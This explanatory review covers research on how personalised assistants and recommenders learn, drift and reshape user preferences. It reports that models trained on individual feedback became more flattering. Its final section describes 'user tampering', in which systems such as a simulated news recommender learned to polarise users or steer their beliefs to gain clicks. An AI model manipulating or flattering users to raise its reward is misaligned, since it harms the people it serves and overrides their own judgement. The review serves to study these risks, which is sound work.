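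Answer length explains part of the results. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.57, and the models with descriptions in their prompts wrote the shortest answers. When the researchers controlled for length, individual training still had an advantage over the generic model, but most of the penalty for descriptions disappeared. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so this is weak evidence against the memory features of leading assistants. Both trained models became more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded this behaviour. The experiment did not measure how it affects people over months.

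The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from that person's profile. On average, the simulated users ranked the four models much as the real people had, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the participant's own conversations and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so inconsistency in the human answers explains only part of the shortfall.

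Simulated users also talked differently from real people. They chose subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users wrote polished messages, praised the assistant more and disclosed more about themselves. After a real person flattered the model, it tended to flatter more on the next turn, but after a simulated user did so, it flattered less. A simulation could therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs with real people.

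The individual results for UPSHIFT and for learning from follow-ups rest on simulated users, so they mainly show that the methods can recover a preference written into a profile. Real people's preferences may be less tidy and harder to recover from what they type. GPT-4o with a profile is also a fairly simple simulator, and newer ones may do better.

### Reactions only to what the system showed

Even honest reactions can mislead when the system has chosen what people react to. Suppose a video service shows a user 900 comedy clips and 100 history clips, and she finishes 270 of the comedy clips and 50 of the history clips. Comedy makes up 84% of the clips she finished, so a simple count suggests that she prefers comedy. But she finished 50% of the history clips and only 30% of the comedy clips, so she was more likely to finish a history clip when shown one.

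Engineers can correct for this by dividing the reactions to each kind of clip by the probability that the service would show that kind. Comedy then counts as 270/0.9 = 300 and history as 50/0.1 = 500, which restores the ratio of 30 to 50. The correction makes the estimate less certain, because each rare history clip now counts nine times as much as a comedy clip. If the service had shown only two history clips and she had finished one, the estimate would still be 50%, but it would be very unreliable.

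Weighting can't estimate her interest in woodworking if the service never showed her any. The correction also assumes that the history clips it showed her were typical. If the service picked the 100 that it expected her to like most, her 50% is weak evidence about the rest. Showing some items at random gives better evidence, though the user may not enjoy them.

Assistants have the same blind spot, since people can't react to answers they weren't given. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point mathematically for a system that estimates how much a person values different qualities, such as accuracy or style, from choices between pairs of answers. A choice provides no direct information about qualities that are the same in both answers. After a hundred comparisons between equally formal answers, the system's estimate of the person's taste for formality still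 depends on its starting assumption and what that assumption implies given the person's other preferences. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how well a system has learned someone's preferences.

### When more viewing means less satisfaction

Even if a platform showed every clip equally often, what people watch could still differ from what they want on reflection, as with the party guest and the potato chips. Kleinberg and colleagues model that example with a user who has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and they treat what the forward-looking side wants as the user's real preferences. They assume the platform is trying to make users happy but can measure only how long they stay.

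After each clip, the user remains truly interested with probability q, so her interest lasts 1/(1 - q) clips on average. These clips have an average value of v, and watching each one costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Each clip also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one automatically. The researchers call this quality "moreishness". Once her interest has ended, it keeps her watching for another p/(1 - p) clips on average, at a cost of W each. Adding the two phases gives:

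session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

net value = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

With illustrative values of v = 1.5 and W = 1, a platform can lengthen the session in two quite different ways.

| Version of the platform | q | p | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 clips | 5 |
| More moreish clips | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 clips | 1 |
| Clips that hold her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 clips | 7 |

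A platform that measures only session length would record the same improvement from both changes. If it kept making its clips more moreish, sessions would grow to about 15 clips and their net value would fall to zero. Beyond that, the forward-looking side would decide not to open the app. Engagement would therefore climb steadily and then drop to nothing, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

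Moreish clips, which are hard to stop watching, may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that in the example the average value v rises by 0.4p. Net value to the user then peaks at 6 when p = 0.5, up from 5 at the start. Session length, however, keeps growing until p is about 0.9, when net value is zero again. A platform could therefore raise engagement and help its users early on, which might give its engineers good reason to trust the measure just before further gains in engagement start to leave users worse off.

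Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory and do not estimate how common the harmful case is. They suggest collecting a little more data to tell the cases apart. A platform could, for example, ask some users the next day whether they were glad they had watched. In their model, the mistake arises even with a well-meaning platform and a user whose tastes don't change from watching clips.

### Keeping up with preferences that drift

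Over a longer period, preferences do move, and old records go out of date. The usual response is to give recent feedback more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model straight from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, by

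γ^(T - t - 1)

where t is when the person made the comparison, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the most recent past step has a weight of 1, one made about 14 steps earlier counts half as much, and one made 50 steps earlier counts for about 8%.

A user's log might contain 30 old comparisons, in which she chose the longer answer 24 times, and 10 recent ones, in which she chose the shorter answer 8 times. If the system counts all 40 equally, the shorter answer wins 14, or 35%. If it gives each old comparison a weight of 0.1 and each recent one a weight of 1, the shorter answer's share rises to 66%, and the system starts writing shorter answers.

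Son and colleagues tested the method on artificial drift. In one experiment, they labelled the older comparisons with one reward model and the newer ones with another. When most labels changed and the change came late, their method predicted current preferences up to about 20% better than standard training. In another, they gradually shifted survey opinions from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method's accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. When preferences did not change, the method did about as well as standard training.

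Discounting old feedback also means learning from less data. In the researchers' analysis, halving the bound on the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed. The best value of γ depends on how much preferences drift in total, which the analysis treats as known but a developer has to guess in practice. If γ is too low, the system overreacts to brief changes in preferences, and if it is too high, the system keeps relying on outdated ones.

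Models that learn from follow-up messages can also adapt when a user's preferences change. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked concise and casual answers, then switched the user's preference to detailed and professional ones after 250 interactions. The model soon changed its style to match.

Neither method can identify why a preference changed. Son and colleagues attribute drift to outside causes such as new information and social influence, but the calculation uses only the prompt, the two answers, the person's choice and the date. The user who turned to shorter answers may have started a job that leaves her less time to read, or her assistant may have given her shorter and shorter answers until long ones felt tiresome. If both histories produce the same logs, the training loss is the same, and so is the resulting model.

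Weighting recent feedback more heavily makes this harder to notice, because it discounts the record of what she wanted before the assistant could have influenced her. It also favours her present preferences over her earlier ones, whatever caused the change. As with the jazz listener, finding out whether the system was responsible would require comparing her with similar users.

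## How recommendation loops amplify or narrow one person's tastes

A recommender system can change what a user likes even if its designers only want it to follow her tastes. If every jazz track makes a listener like jazz slightly more, an app that follows her taste will keep playing her more of it. Researchers have modeled this process with equations that show when the loop would settle by itself and when it would keep going. They have also tested parts of it in experiments on real platforms, though mostly by measuring political attitudes.

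### Three rounds of the same recommendation

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a user's tastes as an arrow. If the first number is for jazz and the second is for folk, the arrow (0.8, 0.6) could describe someone who likes jazz somewhat more than folk. Items are also arrows, and (1, 0) is pure jazz. All arrows have length 1, so only their direction matters. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two arrows and adding the results gives the user's affinity for an item. This user's affinity for pure jazz is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

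After she consumes an item q, her taste p changes to

p + η(p·q)q

and the model then rescales the result to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable she is, and p·q is her affinity for the item. She therefore moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, a pattern called biased assimilation. With η = 0.5, which is much too large to be realistic, three rounds of pure jazz have this effect:

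| Round | Affinity for jazz before | Taste after the update | Taste after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | (1.20, 0.60) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 2 | 0.89 | (1.34, 0.45) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| 3 | 0.95 | (1.42, 0.32) | (0.98, 0.22) |

Each round divides the ratio of folk to jazz by 1 + η. When η is 0.5, the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.50, 0.33 and then 0.22. A smaller η slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. Her affinity for jazz passes 0.99 after 5 rounds if η is 0.5 and after 167 rounds if η is 0.01.

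The listener's taste for folk shrank even though she never heard any folk she disliked. The rescaling shrinks one taste when another grows, so the model can't describe someone who comes to love jazz and likes folk as much as ever. Some of the narrowing is therefore built into the model. The rule also treats disliking something as equivalent to liking its opposite, so repeatedly playing her the exact opposite of jazz, (-1, 0), would push her towards jazz as fast as playing her jazz would.

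In this model, a recommender can do well while knowing very little about the user. It only has to keep showing her an item she likes slightly, and she will come to like it more. With η = 0.5, an initial affinity of 0.1 rises to about 0.985 after ten rounds. A developer looking at the ratings would conclude that the recommendations had improved, even though the item was the same and the user's taste had shifted toward it.

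Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, keeping the user's tastes where they started. Always showing the item closest to her tastes fails because it still moves them towards that item. Choosing at random from a mixture of items can work. Suppose the app has a second item at (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly folk. Her affinity for it is also 0.8, and it lies as far to one side of her taste as pure jazz does to the other. If the app plays each half the time, and she becomes less impressionable as she listens, her taste should settle close to (0.8, 0.6). Her average rating then stays at about 0.8, though it could have climbed towards 1. The method also requires a varied enough catalogue and a good estimate of what she liked at the start.

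### When interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask what happens to a user's interest in one item if a system never stops showing it. In their simplest version,

next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b

where k is how strongly interest feeds on itself and b is a constant push. Interest stays put at exactly one level, -b/k. If k is above 0, interest that starts anywhere else moves away from this level faster and faster. If k is between -2 and 0, interest returns to it.

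If k = 0.1 and b = -0.1, the level is 1. After 50 showings, a user who starts at 1.2 reaches about 24 and a user who starts at 0.8 falls to about -22, so two people who began with nearly the same interest end up at opposite extremes. With k = -0.1 and b = 0.1, both users would instead end up within about 0.001 of 1.

Jiang and colleagues also allow for chance and distinguish two kinds of runaway interest. Interest is "weakly degenerate" if it is certain to pass any given limit at some point, even if it later comes back. This requires little more than some chance of rising whenever interest is above a certain level and some chance of falling whenever it is below. A taste that wandered at random, with no reinforcement, would qualify. Interest is "strongly degenerate" if it eventually stays beyond any given limit. This is guaranteed under more demanding conditions, namely that each step is limited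 in size and that extreme interest is pushed further outward, on average, by at least some fixed amount. The theorem does not establish that such a push exists; that would have to be measured in real users.

In one simulation, recommenders chose 5 of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds, and the simulated user's clicks changed her interests slightly. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed to five items. A recommender given the user's exact current interests narrowed faster than one that learned from her clicks. Adding a little noise to that information sped up the narrowing further, because the system happened to find items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing down.

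They recommend continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item. New items did not stop the runaway for recommenders with perfect information about the user. A steady supply is also hard to maintain when an "item" in the model is a whole category, because a music service can keep adding jazz tracks but will run out of new genres.

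In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) study a more realistic system that describes items by shared features, so a user's response to one jazz track affects its predictions for all jazz. They assume that a user likes an item slightly more often than the system predicts if the item's score is positive, and slightly less often if it is negative. The gap is largest for moderate scores, since people with firm opinions are harder to influence.

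In one model of this feedback loop, a score of 0.7 means the system predicts a 67% chance that the user will like an item. A moderately sensitive user actually likes it 83% of the time. The extra likes lead the system to raise the score, which makes the user like the item even more. At a score of 2, the predicted rate is 88.1% and the actual rate is 88.6%, so the score is still growing, but very slowly. If the items' features vary enough, the scores stay constant only if they are all zero, and the slightest preference is enough to start them changing.

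This result depends heavily on how the model defines the user. In the model, her true preference is always the system's estimate plus a bit more in the same direction, so she has no fixed taste that the estimate could converge to.

Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated a catalogue with a small share of objectionable content and a user who leaned towards it. Cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% did not stop the system from showing her more and more of it, because ordinary items that resembled it led the system towards it. Updating the system's estimate of the user more slowly reduced the amplification.

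The researchers tried a related remedy on Facebook's video feed. They studied users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which the rules allowed, had made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users, the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and they left the feed unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The feed had apparently been showing them more of it than suited them, perhaps because the loop had amplified their taste, or because the system had overestimated a taste that never changed.

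### Familiarity, reward and boredom

These models make different assumptions about how exposure affects people, and psychologists have evidence for several effects. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three of these effects into equations. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Operant conditioning makes people return to what was better than they expected and avoid what was worse. Hedonic adaptation is the return of enjoyment to a person's usual level after a change.

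Suppose an app keeps showing sports clips to someone who mildly dislikes sport. The prediction depends entirely on which effect one assumes:

| Assumption | Effect of each clip | After many clips |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | Moves her away from sport, because she dislikes it | Strong dislike |
| Mere exposure | Moves her towards sport, whatever she thinks of it | Liking |
| Operant conditioning | Moves her towards sport if the clip beats her expectations, and away if it disappoints | Interest that rises and falls |
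| Hedonic adaptation | Returns her to her usual level | Mild dislike, as before |

In the mere-exposure model, each clip moves the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way toward that clip. If the fraction is 0.1, her interest starts at -0.2 and every clip is at 1, her interest rises to -0.08, then 0.03, then 0.13. It approaches 1 but never passes it, so familiarity alone narrows her tastes without making her interest grow indefinitely.

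Operant conditioning gives the strangest result, in which a user's interest can swing repeatedly. A few pleasant surprises raise her expectations until the same content no longer surprises her. A slightly disappointing clip then lowers her interest, but her expectations fall more slowly, so further clips disappoint her more and she ends up bored. The cycle can then start again with different content. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings and suggest that the swings may indicate a fault in their equation.

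The laboratory findings are also mixed. In one study, each additional look at a picture of an invented product raised the rated attractiveness of its proportions by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In other studies, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These exposures are very short, but they suggest that a listener might come to like background music more while tiring of a clip that has her full attention.

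Curmei and colleagues object to models in which interest grows without limit, as it does in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because "infinite" interest in that simulation only means that the user clicks every time. Curmei and colleagues also doubt that real people end up consuming almost only one type of content, and this criticism does apply to the simulation. They did not test any of their own equations on data from a working recommender.

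### Changing real feeds

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known field experiments on those platforms during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but showed people less from sources that shared their politics.

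*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations on a video site built to resemble YouTube. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) ran its experiment on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts before it appeared and moved up or down the political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms.

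In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Some users had previously been on the algorithmic feed and others on the chronological one, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
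|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less from like-minded sources | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced videos | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | Short viewing sessions | Limited |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or less hostile political content | About 1,250 | 10 days | About 2 points out of 100 in warmth towards the other party |
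| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Algorithmic instead of chronological | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Chronological instead of algorithmic | About 3,760 | 7 weeks | 0.02 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero |

The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reports that a third change in the 2020 election studies, reducing reshared posts, did not shift attitudes either. These results count against the idea that the feeds were sustaining people's political attitudes from month to month. However, Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, so opposing effects may have cancelled out.

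Piccardi and colleagues show that content can affect how people feel about their opponents within days. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, their experiment tests only one step in the loop, from what users see to how they feel. It does not show where an ordinary recommender would lead them.

Switching on X's algorithm had a modest effect on users' answers to individual questions. Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

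X's algorithm showed more conservative content to everyone, including Democrats, so it did more than follow each user's leaning. But the change in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If exposure alone changed attitudes, Democrats should have moved somewhat too. Biased assimilation, in which people more readily accept content that fits their existing views, explains the pattern somewhat better. The evidence for this is thin, because the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably and conservative posts made up only about 9% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds.

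### Whether switching off undoes the effect

Switching the algorithm off did not move attitudes back. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this. Users who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, and those accounts also appear in a chronological feed. In chronological order, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' feeds would have been 9 points higher than for users who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off may therefore keep reading posts from accounts they found through it.

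However, the two results come from different people, since no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might explain both people's choice of feed and their reaction to a new one.

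Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, a feed could change someone's tastes a lot over several years, and switching it off for a few weeks would then do very little. With one recommendation a week and η = 0.01, a listener who starts with an affinity for jazz of 0.80 reaches 0.82 after seven weeks of jazz and 0.99 after three years. If the app then plays her only folk for seven weeks, her affinity for jazz falls by just 0.002, because by then she likes folk so little that hearing it hardly changes her tastes. Most long-standing users of an algorithmic feed may be in a similar position.

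### Behaviour, attitudes and tastes

Feeds change behaviour more readily than attitudes. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram with the chronological feed, and switching on X's algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Because recommenders learn from what people do, a change in behaviour can last whether or not their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social cause changed what users did on a platform. The recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the recommender's adaptation, and not just persuasion or novelty, kept them engaged.

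The equations are mainly about tastes, meaning what people enjoy, but the large feed experiments measured political attitudes, meaning opinions about matters such as immigration or Ukraine. Someone could start watching ten times as much angry commentary, come to enjoy it, and still give the same answers about immigration.

Ratings come closer to measuring taste, but systems can influence them too. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021) uses "preference pollution" to mean an unintended link between what a system recommends and how users rate items after consuming them. If an app predicts four stars and the listener then gives four, the prediction may have made her enjoy the track more, or she may have been unsure of her rating and anchored on the prediction.

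Researchers also look at how varied people's consumption is. In its survey of earlier research, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the findings as often conflicting. Variety would be an ambiguous measure even if they agreed. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that only offered items in the direction in which the user's tastes were already moving. It achieved both higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard one, because it led the user from one taste to the next. On a chart of variety this would look like a healthy system. (Systems that learn to steer users because doing so pays off later are a separate problem, as none of the recommenders in these models plans ahead.)

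A more direct test of taste would measure what people choose outside the feed. Researchers could randomly assign listeners to different recommenders for a year, then offer them all the same unfamiliar tracks on another device, without showing any predictions, and record which tracks they choose to hear again.

### What a few weeks can reveal about years

A rise in the listener's affinity for jazz from 0.80 to 0.82 over seven weeks would be hard to detect. If affinities vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the change is 0.1 standard deviations, and an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller study would probably miss the change, even though three years of the same process would make jazz almost her only taste.

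Even if a seven-week experiment found the effect, we still wouldn't know whether it would keep growing. Another listener might also go from 0.80 to 0.82 in that time because jazz was new to her, then stay at 0.82 as the novelty wore off. At the end of the experiment, we couldn't distinguish her from the first listener. Extrapolating the seven-week effect to a year at the same rate assumes that nothing like hedonic adaptation occurs, while treating it as the final effect assumes that nothing like reinforcement does.

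Another problem with experiments that switch a feed off is that both groups may have used the algorithm for years. Comparing people who stop with people who continue can't show what either group would have been like if they had never used it. Randomly assigning individuals also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged, so the comparison misses any loss of variety across users that affects both groups equally.

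None of this is evidence that slow loops exist, because the hypothesis fits a positive result, a null result and an asymmetry between the two. Tracking the change over time would distinguish a slow loop from a passing effect. After six months, the gap between people with and without the recommender should still be widening under reinforcement but should have levelled off under adaptation.

Platforms already run experiments long enough to detect changes in taste. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix periodically keeps a small fraction of its members on an older version of its recommender to measure long-term progress. This test compares two recommenders, so it would miss any effect on taste that they share. Netflix also optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings. Asking both groups a few questions about films that neither version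 had recommended would give some indication of whether their tastes had begun to diverge.

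## When a system is rewarded for changing the user

When a music app plays jazz because a listener likes it, and she comes to like it more as a result, the change is a side effect. The app would have played her the same jazz even if her taste could not change.

Suppose instead that engineers train the app to get as many finished plays as possible over her next 30 choices. She finishes 80% of folk tracks. At first she would finish only 30% of a serial's episodes, but after three episodes she would be hooked and finish 95%. Thirty folk tracks bring 24 finished plays on average, while thirty episodes bring 3 × 0.3 + 27 × 0.95, or about 26.6. The best policy therefore plays the serial from the start, even though she will probably abandon each of the first three episodes. If the episodes had no effect on her taste, thirty of them would bring only 9 finished plays on average, and the best policy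 would play folk.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) turn this comparison into a definition in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations cannot affect what users later like. By this definition, the serial is tampering but the jazz is not. Researchers can run the comparison in a simulation, but not on a live platform.

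### A model with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the set S of states the world can be in, the set A of actions the system can take, the probability T(s'|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s', and the reward R(s, a, s') for that step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the optimisation horizon.

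The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues adds a fifth part, Θ:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Each θ in Θ is a "cognitive state" of the person, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges a step. The transition function becomes T(s', θ'|s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can be worth 10 to someone today and -100 tomorrow.

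The model leaves open whose judgement should count. Of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, the one closest to a recommender trained on clicks is "real-time reward", in which the person judges each step as they are at that moment:

total = sum of R_θ(t)(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) for t = 0 to H - 1

Here θ(t) is the person's cognitive state at step t. Clicks fit this formula because today's click comes from today's user.

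### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the trouble with Bob, who can be in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. At each step, the system either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His judgements are:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System exposes him |
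|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | -100 |
| Influenced | -100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state, so the first exposure scores -100. After that, he is a believer and gives each further exposure 100.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always expose him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | -100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |

Plans that mix the two actions score lower than the better of these totals. Exposing Bob therefore becomes the best plan at a horizon of three steps, and its advantage grows with the horizon. Over ten steps, it scores 800, while leaving him alone scores 100.

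Natural Bob would score the three exposures at -300, because he doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them. The real-time objective counts his objection only at the first step, because Bob's preferences have changed by the second.

The mathematics does not establish that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the nudges. The best policy is the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of it in Diana's.

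The system's influence is harder to defend with different numbers. Suppose a user initially gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for a push, but after a push she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for another push. In both states, she prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while pushing her twice and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Pushing scores higher because it makes her rate everything more highly. On a platform that counts clicks, this could describe a user who has started clicking compulsively.

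### Comparing influence with inaction

To say that a system influenced someone, one needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can follow a policy of doing nothing, written π_noop. The inaction baseline is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under that policy:

P(θ_0, θ_1, ..., θ_(H-1) | π_noop)

A policy influences the person if it changes these probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it does so. If only some of the best policies do, there is no incentive in this sense, although training might still produce one of them. In Bob's case, doing nothing leaves him in his natural state. This is best at horizons of one or two steps, so there is no incentive, but there is one from three steps onwards.

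This definition covers more than user tampering because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for behaving randomly. If random behaviour changes people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the change adds nothing to the reward. They chose the broader definition because side effects can also do harm. The jazz app could meet this definition too, if playing jazz is the best way to follow the listener's taste and jazz changes that taste.

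The baseline is awkward to apply to a recommender because a recommender always has to show something. Estimates of how much the current algorithm influences people would differ depending on whether the baseline is a blank screen, a chronological feed or last year's algorithm.

### Why influence pays over a long enough horizon

Carroll and colleagues' first theorem generalises what happens to Bob. It covers a simple class of cases with a finite number of states, no randomness and a person who has two possible cognitive states. The system can reach a point where a certain action moves the person from the first to the second, and the move is permanent. (Bob falls just outside this class, since he recovers when the system leaves him alone.)

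Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than any policy can earn without ever changing them. The theorem states that, if the horizon is long enough, every best policy under real-time reward changes the person.

Influencing the user can increase total reward because the system loses reward once and gains it at every later step. In Bob's case, the first exposure scores -100 where inaction would have scored 10, a loss of 110. Each later step then gains 90, so two more steps make up the loss. If each later step gained only 1, this would take 110 steps, but influence would still yield more reward over a long enough horizon.

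The theorem is about the best policies, and training may not find one. It also holds only if the changed user yields more reward over the long run, which would not be true of someone who gets hooked on a serial and then deletes the app in disgust.

### What a longer horizon changes

Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of the horizon to explain why keeping it short is only sometimes an effective safeguard.

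A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If winning someone over takes ten steps, training on five-step tasks can't produce a policy that does it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as with Bob. Both effects favour short horizons. The third favours longer ones, because some influence raises reward immediately and does its damage later, and a short horizon leaves that damage out of the calculation.

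Clickbait is their example. With invented numbers, suppose a news reader clicks on headlines at these rates:

| Reader's state | Ordinary headline | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 80% |
| Disillusioned | 10% | 5% |

Clickbait leaves a reader disillusioned on her next visit, and an ordinary headline restores her trust. A system that maximizes clicks one visit at a time shows her clickbait when she is trusting, because she then clicks on it 80% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary headline. On the next visit, it shows her an ordinary headline, which she mostly ignores, and the cycle repeats. She clicks on 45% of visits on average, but would have clicked on 50% if the system had always shown her ordinary headlines.

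Looking two visits ahead is enough to fix this. Starting with clickbait brings at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 clicks, while starting with an ordinary headline can bring 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The second plan ends with clickbait, but a system that makes a new two-visit plan at every visit always shows an ordinary headline and never reaches the clickbait step. If training treats the two visits as a complete task, the best policy does end with clickbait, because the clicks lost as a result would come after the task ends and so aren't counted.

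Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that such a change could remove clickbait but reward the system for forming addictive habits, which take longer to establish.

There may be no single horizon beyond which influence is always the better choice. In one constructed case, inaction earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A shorter horizon is too short to recover the initial loss, and a longer one includes too many later steps, when the influenced person provides little reward. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the range where influence is best.

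### A simulated news recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The five users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The moderately left-wing user initially clicked 30% of left-wing articles, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones.

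The researchers gave the system one way to change users. When a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles tended to rise, up to a limit of 75%, and the reverse held for right-wing users. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They then used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation.

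With left-wing users, the policy it learned had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles and identified the type of user from the clicks. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. No recommendations could polarise the centrist user, and the ones she received followed her initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training.

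How far this carries over to real feeds depends on the size of the effect built into the simulation. If each right-wing article multiplied the moderately left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, eight right-wing articles would raise that chance from 30% to 64%. The system would lose about 1.6 clicks by showing those eight, because she clicks on 10% of right-wing articles and would have clicked on 30% of left-wing ones, but it would gain about 5 clicks over the next 15 left-wing articles. If the multiplier were 1.01, her chance of clicking would rise only to 32.5% and the gain would be about 0.4 clicks, so polarising her would lose clicks overall. The system would have to show her about 65 left-wing articles after the first eight to recover the lost clicks, which is more than twice the length of the simulated session.

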